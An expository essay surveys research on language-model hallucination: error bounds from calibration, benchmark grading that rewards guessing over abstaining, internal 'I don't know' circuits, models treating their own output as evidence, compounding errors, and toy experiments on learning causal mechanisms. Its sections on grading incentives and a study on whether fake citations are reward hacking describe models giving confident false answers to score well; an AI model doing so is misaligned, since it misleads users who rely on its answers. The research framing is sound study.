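The argument depends mostly on its second premise, whose meaning is unclear. If a "sensible" explanation is one with only true premises and valid steps, the conclusion follows, but only because this definition assumes that the model's beliefs are true. If "sensible" means reasonable given the evidence, the conclusion is false, because Jack and Jill may like each other without dating. Coppola accepts that many questions have only probable answers, such as whether Julius Caesar really escaped from a pirate ship. A model that always gives the more likely answer will sometimes say something false.

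Perhaps a sensible model answers only when it has sufficient grounds. That would prevent most hallucinations, but by abstention. If asked for a stranger's birthday, such a model would decline because it had no grounds for any date, whether or not it had any causal knowledge.

### The Is-It-Valid problem

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove that a model trained to predict text well will make certain errors even if its training text contains none. They do this by comparing the task of generating valid text with the task of recognising it.

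Take all plausible texts and divide them into a set V of valid texts and a set E of errors. Then build a test in which half the items are valid texts, drawn as often as they occur in the training distribution, and half are errors picked at random, each equally likely. The task is to label each item valid or invalid. Any language model can serve as the classifier, because it assigns a probability to every text. We label a text valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors. Kalai and colleagues show that

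err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The terms have the following meanings:

- err is the probability that a text generated by the model is an error.
- err_iiv is the share of test items that the classifier labels wrongly.
- |V|/|E| is the number of valid texts divided by the number of errors. It is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right.
- δ is a measure of miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to the texts above the threshold and the total probability of those same texts in the training distribution.

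The proof considers the classifier's two possible mistakes. If it labels an error valid, the model generates that error with probability above 1/|E|. The error makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test, so it adds at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv. If the classifier labels valid texts invalid, the model assigns each of them a probability of at most 1/|E|, or at most |V|/|E| in total. When δ is zero, the texts below the threshold have the same total probability in the model as in the training distribution, so any of that probability the model doesn't assign to valid texts must go to errors.

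We can check the bound on Colin Merivale, a name from the paper's examples, by assuming that his birthday appears nowhere in the training text. Of the 365 possible statements about it, 364 are false. A model with no information gives each date a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier labels every date invalid. It is wrong only about the true date, which makes up half the test, so err_iiv is 1/2. No date lies above the threshold, so δ is 0. The bound is then 1 − 1/364 and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, both about 99.73%.

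The bound matters because next-token training pushes δ towards zero. If the model gives too much total probability to the texts above the threshold, multiplying their probabilities by a number slightly below 1 and rescaling the rest to compensate would lower the loss. Kalai and colleagues show that δ equals the rate at which the loss changes under this adjustment, so a model flexible enough to make it has a δ near zero once the loss reaches a minimum. They cite OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after next-token training and less so after reinforcement learning.

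### The birthday case

For arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues derive a bound from the training data alone. They call a question a singleton if its answer appears exactly once in the training data, and they write sr for the number of singletons divided by the number of training examples, N. With at least 99% probability,

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any one question. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, a calibrated base model, meaning a network fresh from next-token training, should err on at least about 20% of birthday questions.

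The errors concern people whose birthdays the training text never mentions. The number of birthdays it mentions only once indicates how many such people to expect. This method goes back to Alan Turing. If 20 of 100 birthday notices are about people who appear in no other notice, the next notice has roughly a 20% chance of being about someone new, because a new notice is about as likely as an old one to match none of the others.

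The figure of about 20% assumes a lot of training data. With perfect calibration, the formula gives a minimum error rate of only 7.7% for a million training examples and 18% for 100 million. The paper also proves that some calibrated model can keep the rate below about 20.1% with 100 million examples, so no general argument could give a much higher minimum.

Knowing everything about what causes births would hardly change this. In a structural causal model, a person's date of birth is a function of the date of conception, the course of the pregnancy and perhaps a hospital's timetable. A language model could learn this function perfectly and still lack its inputs for Colin Merivale, which are as arbitrary as his birthday and much less likely to appear in print. Even if causal knowledge narrowed every missing birthday to a season of 91 days, a guess about an unseen person would be wrong 90 times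 in 91 instead of 364 times in 365, and the overall error rate would fall from 19.9% to 19.8%.

Causal knowledge helps when the training text contains facts from which the answer can be inferred. If the text gives the birthday of Colin's twin sister, a model that has learned that twins come from one pregnancy can almost always work out his. The number of arbitrary facts in a body of text therefore depends partly on what the model can infer, and better causal knowledge would reduce it somewhat. The theorem excludes cases like Colin's by assuming that the answers to different questions are independent.

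### Where a better model would help

In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, an earlier version of this work, Kalai and Vempala (2024) contrast arbitrary facts, such as who ate a tuna sandwich last Tuesday, with systematic ones, such as 572 < 120,523. They find no statistical reason for a model to hallucinate about systematic facts, because it can learn the rule that determines them. They also find none for facts that appear many times in the training data. Models rarely get national capitals wrong, for example. However, they often invent references to books and articles, even though most real publications appear in several places. Kalai and Vempala suggest limited capacity as a possible cause, since the network stores many other kinds of information in the same parameters.

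Kalai and colleagues attribute errors of this type to a poor model. Either no setting of the network's parameters can express the pattern, or training has failed to find one that does. Their example of the first case is a trigram model, which predicts each word from the previous two. It has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" in the same way, so it chooses wrongly between "her mind" and "his mind" at least half the time. A model that sees the first word can avoid the error.

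Causal ignorance can have the same effect. A model that takes the council's free umbrellas as a sign of a wet street would say "wet" and be wrong 63% of the time, while a model that knows the causal structure would say "dry" and be wrong 37% of the time. The remaining errors occur when rain or the cleaning lorry has wet the street. To avoid them, the model would need a record of that day or would have to say "I don't know".

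But many poor-model errors have nothing to do with causes. When Kalai and colleagues asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten trials. Language models receive the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K, which makes its letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and found the single D.

The table takes its causes and examples from Kalai and colleagues. The last column applies the reasoning above to each.

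| Cause of error | Example | Could causal knowledge help? |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary fact | A stranger's birthday | Only if the text records enough about this particular case |
| Poor model | Counting letters | Only if what the model lacks is a causal mechanism |
| Unfamiliar type of question | Is a pound of feathers lighter than a pound of lead? | Often, because a mechanism can still hold when the wording or setting changes |
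| Computational hardness | Decrypting a message without the key | No, because knowing how the cipher works does not make it feasible to break |
| Falsehoods in the training text | Conspiracy theories | Perhaps, if the falsehood conflicts with a mechanism the model has learned |

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, extend Kalai and Vempala's result to uncalibrated models. They define innovation as the probability a model assigns to statements outside its training data, and prove that innovation leads to hallucination with high probability. More data does not remove the problem as long as the model keeps innovating. Their proof assumes that, given the training data, every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. If each unseen statement has a 1 in 365 chance of being true and a model devotes 10% of its output to such statements, almost all of that 10% will be false.

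The assumption is reasonable for birthdays but fails for facts that follow from an underlying structure, such as which moves are legal in a new chess position. Knowledge of rules or causes makes some unseen statements much more probable than others, so the theorem does not show that a model with such knowledge must hallucinate whenever it says something new.

The obvious remedy for hallucinations about arbitrary facts is to look the facts up. Liu and colleagues point out that a model with perfect retrieval may still misinterpret what it finds or fail to resolve a conflict between two sources. A causal model might help with some of those errors, but it could not replace the lookup.

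### Why models guess

Developers train base models further, partly to reduce hallucination, and Kalai and colleagues attribute the errors that remain to grading. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A random guess at a birthday therefore earns 1/365 of a point on average, so guessing is always better than abstaining. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for abstention and one gave partial credit. Developers use such scores to choose between models, so they can favour models that guess without intending to.

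"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes including the penalty for a wrong answer in each test question. If a correct answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns zero, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds t. At t = 75%, a wrong answer loses three points.

The *Nature* version of the paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), adds experiments. The researchers asked two OpenAI models the 4,326 factual questions in the SimpleQA test, first without mentioning the grading, and then with a note that only correct answers earned credit, so the model should make its best guess.

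| Model and instruction | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, grading not mentioned | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, grading not mentioned | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

When told to guess, GPT-5-mini and o4-mini get about the same number of answers right, which suggests that their knowledge of what the test covers is about equal. Without that instruction, GPT-5-mini makes little more than a quarter as many errors as o4-mini, and nearly all of that gap comes from how often each model answers. Someone who compared only the hallucination rates might wrongly conclude that GPT-5-mini represents the world much more accurately.

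In a second experiment, Kalai and colleagues had four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, answer each question twice. Each model then judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they did not. The scores imply that GPT-5's error rate fell from about 44% to 14%, while its share of correct answers fell from 49% to 42%. The procedure adds no causal or other knowledge of the world. It lowers all four models' ordinary accuracy scores, which gives developers a reason not to adopt it.

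These experiments show that abstention reduces errors and that common scoring rules discourage it, but they do not show how much of the hallucination in current models those rules have caused. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, a preregistered study from November 2026, makes the same point about the 2025 paper, which names both inability and incentives as causes without separating them empirically. The 2026 study proposes to separate them by comparing questions about obscure but real things with questions that have no answer. A model is about equally unable to answer either type, but the honest reply is different for each.

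A model can avoid errors by abstaining, despite the bound, because abstaining breaks calibration. Moving 90% of the probability from dates of birth to "I don't know" adds 3.3 bits of loss each time the training text gives a date. Such a model has a large δ, so the bound allows an error rate of zero. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, states that hallucinations are not inevitable, because models can abstain when uncertain.

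Kalai and colleagues describe a system that never hallucinates. It combines a calculator with a database of questions and answers, and outputs "I don't know" for everything else. It contains no causal model, so causal knowledge is not necessary for avoiding false statements. But Liu and colleagues object to abstention because the task still fails, and their objection applies fully to this system, which is of little use outside its database.

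### Self-knowledge as a rival explanation

A model can abstain at the right times only if it has some indication of whether it can answer. This suggests an alternative to the error link. Hallucination could fall because models get better at detecting when they don't know the answer, regardless of how well they represent the world's mechanisms.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked for such a mechanism inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic scientists expose how AI actually thinks*, they found a circuit that makes the model decline to answer by default. When the model recognises a person or thing it has information about, other features suppress this circuit and the model answers. The model can hallucinate when it recognises a name but lacks the particular fact, which may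 explain why it can give wrong answers about a celebrity but decline to discuss someone it doesn't recognise.

Experiments on the Gemma models support a causal role for this recognition. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) used sparse autoencoders, tools that split a network's activations into simpler features, to find directions that indicate whether the model recognises a name. Strengthening one direction made the model refuse questions about people it knew, and strengthening another made it invent details about people it didn't. The directions came from autoencoders trained on the base model, but they also controlled refusals in the chat version. Next-token training seems to produce a form of self-knowledge that later training uses. If so, prediction could reduce hallucination without teaching the model anything about causes in the world.

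But a model that recognizes an entity may still get facts about it wrong. *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, a forum post on a small Google model, reports that the same type of intervention worked in Arabic even where the model confidently placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai. In August 2025, Anthropic's researchers reported on their Transformer Circuits Thread that asking a model to play a child strengthened its "I don't know" features on a question it could normally answer, so these features respond to the role as well as to the model's knowledge.

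In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how often models answer despite an internal signal that they should not. For each question, they took the model's highest score for a token that begins an answer and subtracted its highest score for one that begins an abstention. A positive margin means the model is about to answer. They tested ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on answerable and unanswerable questions. If we pick one question of each type at random, the answerable one has the higher margin about 81% of the time, so the models do carry information about what they can answer. But the margin was still positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions.

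The researchers traced the decision to about 5% of the networks' components. Those in earlier layers push towards answering, and those in later layers push against it, often too weakly. A small classifier trained on these components chose correctly between answering and abstaining 12.2 percentage points more often than the margin itself, with no change to the model's knowledge of the world. Nguyen and colleagues therefore describe hallucination as a failure of control. Their data only partly fit that description, because the signal ranks one pair in five wrongly, which also reflects some ignorance about what the model knows. They also count any substantive answer to an unanswerable question as a failure, but some of these answers are "unknown" rather than false under the definition used here.

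When a model's confidence is a weak signal of whether it is right, withholding doubtful answers also discards many correct ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) distinguishes calibration from discrimination, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. A model that is right 75% of the time and reports 75% confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help choose which answers to withhold. In a simulation of a well-calibrated model with a more informative signal and a 25% error rate, cutting errors to 5% meant discarding 52% of the correct answers. Out of 100 questions, the model would go from 75 correct answers to 36. To reduce errors without losing so many correct answers, a developer has to improve either the signal or the model's knowledge, and causal knowledge can improve the model's knowledge on questions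 whose answers are determined by causal structure.

Causal knowledge might also improve the signal. A model that has learned how the caretaker's street gets wet has a basis for answering questions about rainy days and declining those about dry days, when the answer depends on the unrecorded lorry. Without that basis, a model that only recognises the street's name might answer both with equal confidence.

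## When a model takes its own words as evidence

A model that abstains when unsure depends on its confidence, but its own output can raise that confidence without adding any information. A model trained to predict what informed people do or write may treat its own output as if an informed person had produced it, and so as evidence about the world. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) calls this error self-delusion. It matters for the error link because even a perfect predictor, which has learned everything its training data could teach, can draw false conclusions once it generates the sequence itself.

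### The prize and the frog

One of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog, and each box is equally likely to hold the prize. An expert knows which box has the prize and always opens it. A model trains on records of many rounds, which show the box the expert opened and its contents, but not what the expert knew. We write θ for the prize's location, a for the opened box and o for its contents.

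The model predicts as well as possible. It gives each box a 50% chance of being the expert's choice. Once the expert opens box 1, the model predicts a prize with certainty and is always right.

Now the model takes the expert's place. It has no information about where the prize is, so it picks at random, in line with its 50% forecast. Suppose it picks box 1. The pick looks the same as an expert's pick in the records, so the model again predicts a prize with certainty, although the true chance is 1/2. It would make the same prediction after picking box 2.

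In the records, θ determined a. The model's own pick has no connection to θ, so it is an intervention, do(a). The two ways of updating on a pick and its result are:

Pick read as evidence: P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) · P(a | θ) · P(o | θ, a)

Pick treated as an intervention: P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) · P(o | θ, a)

The sign ∝ means that we rescale the results to add up to 1. The intervention deletes the term P(a | θ), the probability that an expert who knew θ would have made this choice. Before anyone opens the box there is no o, so the last term drops out as well:

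| After the model picks box 1 | Pick read as evidence | Pick treated as an intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Weight for "prize in box 1" | 1/2 × 1 = 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Weight for "prize in box 2" | 1/2 × 0 = 0 | 1/2 |
| Probability that the prize is in box 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Predicted chance of winning | 1 | 1/2 |

If a frog then jumps out of box 1, the second formula correctly places the prize in box 2. The first formula gives both boxes a weight of zero, because no expert in the records found a frog.

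The delusion can also persist through repeated losses. Ortega and colleagues simulate a gambling machine with five arms, one of which pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert picks the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. If a model treats its own picks as evidence, each pick multiplies the odds that the chosen arm is the best, relative to any other arm, by six. A loss divides those odds by three, so they still double when the arm loses. In three sample runs of 20 rounds each, this model settled on a wrong arm twice, and in one of those runs it picked that arm 19 times and won five. A model that treated its picks as interventions chose the best arm in at least four of the last five rounds of every run.

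We need to know the causal graph to apply the correct formula. Suppose a stagehand waits until someone picks a box and then puts the prize in it. The records would look the same, but the pick would cause the prize's location, so we would be right to be certain that the prize is in the picked box. As with the two lights, we cannot tell from observational data which story is true.

### From boxes to sentences

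In text, θ stands for whatever the writer knew or intended but did not write down. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that doesn't know who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". Suppose the model had given Maxwell a 20% chance, and that people who name Maxwell in such a sentence are right 95% of the time. If the model treats its own sentence as though one of those people had written it, its probability for Maxwell rises to 95%, whereas if it treats the sentence as an intervention, the probability stays at 20%. In the first case, the model may go on to describe Maxwell's other papers with unjustified confidence.

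Self-delusion explains why a model might become surer of a false claim and build on it, but not why it first made the claim, which was a guess about a missing fact. In a conversation, the user's words remain evidence, because the user may know things the model doesn't. The model should drop only the terms for its own words when it updates its beliefs.

Self-delusion does not arise when the context reveals the hidden variable. If the prompt includes the paper's title page, generating a name adds no information, because the model can already read it there. Ortega and colleagues expect the effect to be negligible when the observations contain enough information about what the expert knew. Self-delusion should therefore be worst for arbitrary facts missing from the context, and weak for structure-determined facts when the prompt gives the rules and the current state, as in a chess problem.

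### Teaching the difference

Ortega and colleagues propose two training signals. In factual teaching, which applies to observations, the model predicts the contents of the box and is trained on the ordinary loss. Counterfactual teaching applies to the model's own actions. The model predicts the expert's choice and then makes its own. The expert, who knows θ, reveals the right choice, and the loss depends on the probability the model gave it. The game then continues from the model's choice, which carries no information about θ, so a model that treats it as evidence predicts badly and gets a higher loss.

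This method needs an expert available throughout training, because recordings are not enough. If the model picks box 2 where the recorded expert picked box 1, the recording doesn't show what would have happened next. Another recording that starts with box 2 doesn't help, since its expert may have faced a different θ. Ortega and colleagues leave training from recordings alone as an open problem.

Douglas and colleagues prove that the model does not need the expert if it retrains on its own actions and their real outcomes. If it plays 1,000 rounds of the box game at random, about 500 end with a frog, and training on those rounds teaches it that its picks win half the time. Because its picks did not depend on θ, observing a pick in these records gives the same probabilities as intervening on it. Retraining works only if the records include the real outcomes. Ortega and colleagues warn that adding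 a model's generated text to its training data merely confirms its delusions.

Douglas and colleagues tested the remedy on a padlock with 15 switches. Ten settings of the code never changed, and the other five varied at random from game to game. A small transformer learned from experts who knew the whole code, so when it played, it predicted that its guesses at the five varying settings would open the lock. The researchers measured the gap between its predictions and the true probabilities. Retraining on its own games removed the false certainty, cutting this gap from 1.39 to 0.18. A predictor that is certain of an event with a true chance of one in four scores 1.39. The share of games the model solved rose only from 16.3% to 17.1%, because retraining could not supply the varying settings.

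They tested only small games, but they suggest that developers already apply this remedy when training language models on ratings of the models' own answers. For factual claims, the remedy would work only as well as the raters can tell true from false.

### Do language models recognise their own words?

A simpler explanation for why a model sticks to a false claim is that writers seldom state an answer and retract it in the next sentence, so the most likely continuation of a mistake is text that agrees with it. The model's estimate of the facts need not have changed. Self-delusion predicts that the model's own claim should affect its answers about as much as the same claim from another informed writer. The simpler explanation predicts that a cue that makes a correction likely should bring back the right answer.

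Base models seem to treat their own words like anyone else's, as the self-delusion argument assumes. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) measured entropy, the spread of a model's forecast for the next token, while models read replies to the same 20 prompts. The base version of Llama-3.1-70B had nearly the same entropy on replies from its instruction-trained version as on replies from other models. The instruction-trained version had clearly lower entropy on its own replies than on other models' replies. This difference was near zero in models with about 2 billion parameters and reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats at about 70 billion.

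Later training therefore gives large models a signal that separates their own text from other text. But this does not show that they discount their own claims. Lower entropy means a model is more certain of the next word, which it could be without being more certain of the facts. Asvin G. and Lindsey trace part of the effect to an internal measure of how surprising the latest token was, which is very different from a representation of who wrote it.

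A model can become more confident in an answer just because it sees that it gave that answer. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, asked Google's Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city. They then asked again, either showing or hiding its first answer, and in some trials added advice from a fictitious second model. Gemma changed its answer 32.5% of the time when it could not see the first one and 13.1% when it could. Without advice, its confidence was almost perfectly calibrated when the answer was hidden and about 21 percentage points too high when it was visible.

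Self-delusion would explain that rise in confidence, but two further tests count against that explanation. When the researchers attributed the visible answer to another model of similar size, the effect vanished. Gemma switched 33.2% of the time with the answer visible and 31.3% with it hidden. A model that mistook its own answer for an informed writer's should have given the other model's answer some weight too. The bias also persisted when the prompt listed the latitudes of 400 invented cities, which gave the model everything it needed to answer. Kumaran and colleagues attribute the effect to a drive for self-consistency, which is closer to the simpler explanation.

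In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) placed identical errors either in the user's message or in the model's own reply. When a user wrote that 1 + 1 is 3, a model would explain that the answer is 2, but it stopped without correcting the error when the same words were in its own reply. Across 14 models without special training in reasoning, the rate of correct answers was on average 64.5% lower when the error was in the model's own reply. Self-delusion should not arise here, because nothing about 1 + 1 is hidden.

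Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced this gap by 89.3%. The word contains no arithmetic, so the models already had the knowledge they needed. Tsui found almost no self-correction words in ordinary instruction-training data but many in data generated by reasoning models, which showed little or no gap. Training one model on 5,306 reasoning examples reduced its gap by 76%. These results fit the simpler explanation well. However, the 64.5% applies to planted errors. When a user presented models with errors they had made themselves and left uncorrected, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) notes that earlier work on self-correction had not formally explained why generating a token makes an error in it harder to detect.

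### Errors that build on errors

A model's earlier errors make later ones more likely, though most of the evidence can be explained without assuming that the model has a false belief about the world. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a list of words with a number for each and asked them to keep a running total as new words arrived. They rewrote the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's earlier totals was wrong. A later step counted as correct if the model added properly to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. Accuracy at the hundredth turn still fell as the share of inserted errors rose, including in models with more than 200 billion parameters whose accuracy was nearly perfect when the history had no errors.

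The formula (1 − e)ⁿ, which LeCun's critics and supporters argue over, therefore overestimates the reliability of these models, because their chance of an error grows after each mistake, and underestimates the reliability of models that recover. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering were unaffected even when every earlier total was wrong, and their written reasoning did not refer to those totals.

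Sinha and colleagues explain the effect by saying that the model produces the most likely continuation of a text full of mistakes. This partly overlaps with the explanation that the model takes its own words as evidence. In other people's text, a run of wrong sums is good evidence that the writer is careless. If a model infers from its own mistakes that the writer is careless and so makes more of them, it is treating its output as evidence about the author, although not about the numbers.

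In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) checked successive claims in long factual answers. In the smallest Qwen3 model, a claim was 1.08 times as likely to be false after a false claim as after a true one. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the ratio was 1.71. Chakrabarti controlled for hard topics by using only answers that contained both true and false claims, but a hard passage within an answer could still produce a run of errors.

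The paper's title also makes the results sound worse than they are, because larger models made false claims less often after both true and false ones. As the models grew, the chance of a false claim after a true one fell from 74% to 29%, which implies a fall from about 80% to 50% after a false one.

Chakrabarti also intervened after the first false claim. A stronger model scored each of the weaker model's candidate tokens, and the procedure suppressed those on which the two models' disagreement was far from average. This cut later false claims by 35% to 74%. Later errors can thus be avoided even after a false claim, but because the procedure uses the stronger model's knowledge, it can't show that the weaker model had treated its own claim as true.

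A false claim made early in a conversation often isn't repeated later. *HalluHard* (2026) measured the share of incorrect references in a model's first reply that reappeared in later replies. It ranged from 3.7% for DeepSeek-Reasoner to 20.5% for GPT-5.2. Reasoning lowered the share to 12.5% for GPT-5.2 but raised it from 5.4% to 9.4% for GPT-5.

Sometimes a model simply copies from its earlier replies. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asked for code using one method of plotting data and later asked for another method. The model kept a setting that suited only the first method, which introduced a bug. When the researchers removed its earlier reply, it wrote correct code. Across four models, replacing each earlier reply with a one-sentence summary often worked at least as well as keeping the full text.

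*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports the result closest to self-delusion. The researchers interrupted a model's reasoning about a move on a grid and added a sentence in which it seemed to look at the grid again and find that its second-choice move was correct, though it had not looked again. The model switched to that move every time when its confidence in its original choice was below 70%, and 62.5% of the time when that confidence was at least 95%. People who write that they checked again usually did, and the model responded as if the added report were true. It may also have been continuing the text in the most natural way, since "the correct move here is" already commits the writer to an answer.

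## Training experiments: do networks that learn to predict learn the mechanism?

Nobody can write down the mechanism that produced the text on the internet, so researchers can't compare it with what a language model has learned. Instead, they build small artificial worlds. They choose a mechanism, generate data from it, train a network to predict the data, and check whether the network has learned the mechanism. These experiments bear on whether learning to predict teaches a network causal structure. They provide little evidence about whether learning that structure reduces hallucination, because a toy network that outputs numbers makes few claims of the kind people call hallucinations.

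### Counterfactual answers without counterfactual examples

Butkus and Kriegeskorte built their world from SCMs with four variables. Each variable is the sum of some random noise, a constant, and the earlier variables multiplied by weights:

Vⱼ = Uⱼ + wⱼⱼ + Σ wᵢⱼVᵢ, summing over all i < j

Here Uⱼ is the noise, wⱼⱼ is the constant, and wᵢⱼ is the effect of Vᵢ on Vⱼ. Each of the ten w's is −1, 0 or 1, which gives 3¹⁰ = 59,049 different SCMs. Each SCM has a four-letter name.

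The researchers then wrote a training text in an artificial language with two types of string. A data string gives an SCM's name, up to two interventions, and the values of the four variables in one noisy sample. An inference string gives an SCM's name, one or two observations and up to two interventions, followed by the correct answer to a counterfactual question, stated as the mean and standard deviation of each variable.

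For example, suppose V₂ = V₁ + 1 plus noise, and we observe V₁ = 2.0 and V₂ = 3.3. Without noise, V₂ would have been 3.0, so the noise was 0.3. If V₁ had been −1.0, V₂ would have been 0.3 with the same noise. A learner that ignored the noise would answer 0.0, which is the best forecast for a new case with V₁ forced to −1.0 but the wrong answer for this one.

A 12-layer transformer learned to predict the next token of these strings over 300 rounds of training, each with about 1.2 million strings. For 1,000 randomly chosen SCMs, it received only data strings. When the researchers asked it counterfactual questions about those SCMs, its predicted means were off by 0.016 on average, compared with 2.237 for a baseline that always gives the average answer. Numbers in the language have one decimal place, so the error is about a sixth of the smallest difference that can be expressed. The error was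 0.017 on SCMs that did have counterfactual examples, so the lack of such examples did not make the network less accurate.

This is direct evidence against the strict version of the causal-parrots conjecture, that a model answers a causal question correctly only if the answer was in its training data. The network must have learned a method of counterfactual inference from the other SCMs, found the weights of these 1,000 SCMs from their data strings, and combined the two.

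However, the training text contained many interventions. In one data string, V₃ is set to −1.5 and the values of all four variables follow, with a special token that distinguishes setting a value from observing it. The causal hierarchy theorem concerns observational data, so it didn't rule out this result. The result does refute the stronger claim that a network trained on prediction can never learn more than associations. The experiment doesn't test whether a network can learn causes from observation alone.

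Simply deleting the interventions would not have made the test hard either. In all 59,049 SCMs, causal effects run only from lower-numbered to higher-numbered variables, and no two variables share a hidden cause. Anyone who knew this could find the weights from observational data by ordinary regression.

Two other features made the task easier than the one a language model faces. The training data included roughly 174 million correct answers to counterfactual questions about the other 58,049 SCMs, whereas ordinary text contains few worked counterfactuals, many of them wrong. Each of the 1,000 test SCMs also has 20 neighbours that differ from it in only one weight, and nearly all of those neighbours had counterfactual examples in the training data. The experiment therefore shows that a network can generalise within a densely sampled family of mechanisms, but not that it could handle a new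 type of mechanism. In a thread about the study, Butkus (2025) lists real language models and more complex causal structures as open questions.

### Reading and overwriting the weights

Butkus and Kriegeskorte also looked for the SCM inside the network. They trained linear probes to read each weight from the activations at the last letter of the SCM's name, then tested them on 1,000 unseen SCMs. Guessing would be correct 33% of the time. The best probes read the constant of V₁ correctly almost every time, and the effects of V₁ on V₂ and of V₂ on V₃ about three-quarters of the time, but the constant of V₄ only half the time.

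Yet the network's answers, which depend on all ten weights, were almost perfect. The network must therefore encode some of the information in a form that a linear probe misses, or compute it at a later position, so a low probe score does not prove that a structure is absent.

A high score can mislead too, because a network may carry information that it never uses. To check, the researchers took an SCM in which V₁ had no effect on V₂. They adjusted the third layer's activations step by step until the probe's output indicated an effect of 1, then let the network finish its calculation. Its answers matched the correct answers for an SCM with that effect. This is much better evidence than the probes alone, because the answers changed as the altered equations require.

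That network stored the weights in its parameters during training. *Counterfactual reasoning* (Miller, Schölkopf and Guo, 2025) studied whether a transformer can reason about a system it first sees in the prompt. The prompt contains inputs and outputs of an unfamiliar linear function, followed by a counterfactual question: what would the output in one of these cases have been with a different input? The network has to work out the noise in that case and apply it to the new input, as in the example with V₁ and V₂. Transformers learned to do this, and did better with more layers and more varied training data. Their training included counterfactual answers, so the experiment shows that networks can learn the method through prediction when the data demonstrate it, but not that they can discover it without such examples.

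### Inferring a common cause from observation

Mohammadpour and Franke (2026), in *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes*, used no interventions. Their world has three separate contexts, each with one parent variable and two children. Every variable is either plus or minus. The parent is plus half the time, and each child copies it with a fixed probability of 70%, 80% or 90%, depending on the context. The training text consists of triplets of symbols in random order, so a symbol's position does not show whether it stands for the parent or a child.

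In one context, the researchers never trained the network to predict the parent after seeing both children. Bayes' rule gives the correct answer. If each child copies the parent 90% of the time, one plus child makes the odds of a plus parent 9 to 1. Two plus children make the odds 81 to 1, a probability of 98.8%, and one plus and one minus child leave the odds even.

The researchers trained 45 transformers, each with 4,051 parameters. The networks' forecasts were about ten times as far from the exact probabilities on the withheld cases as they were overall, but still far closer than a random baseline. They also found an internal quantity that tracked the evidence about the parent. Changing this quantity altered the forecasts roughly as Bayes' rule predicts. The networks had learned, in two contexts, a rule for inferring an unseen cause from its effects, and had applied it in a third.

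The word "cause" here comes from the researchers' description of how they generated the data. If the first child instead determined the parent, and the parent then determined the second child, with the same copying probabilities, the text would have the same statistics, as with the two lights. Only an intervention could distinguish the two worlds. With 90% copying, forcing the first child to plus would leave the second child's chance of being plus at 50% in the original world but raise it to 82% in the alternative. The networks had learned which variable connects the other two and how to infer its value, but they could not have learned the direction of the arrows from the data. Mohammadpour and Franke stress that there are theoretical limits on how much causal structure anyone can recover.

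Mohammadpour and Franke's design does avoid an ambiguity found in many training experiments, where each token depends directly on a particular earlier token, so a network that copies this dependence seems to have discovered a cause. They distinguish the causal steps inside the model from the causal processes behind the data. In ordinary text, the next word often depends on something not stated outright earlier in the text, such as what the writer intends, and the hidden parent is a simple version of this.

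### A causal discovery that did not survive its controls

Lade and colleagues studied a network whose weights had seemed to reveal a causal graph. The network passes all the variables through a narrow layer, with one table of weights leading in and another leading out. Multiplying the two tables gives a number for each pair of variables, and they treated a large number as an arrow from one variable to the other. The early results looked excellent but did not hold up under five controls.

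Two of the controls compared the network with simpler methods. A plain linear model with the same narrow layer matched or beat the network on all six artificial data sets. On a three-variable model of the atmosphere, the linear model scored 0.94 and the original network 0.52, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing. In another comparison, the best of four regression methods recovered the graph better than the network in 42 of 48 settings. The best method was usually Lasso, which sets weak effects to zero. The network's weights had seemed to reveal causes because they contained an ordinary regression from each moment to the next.

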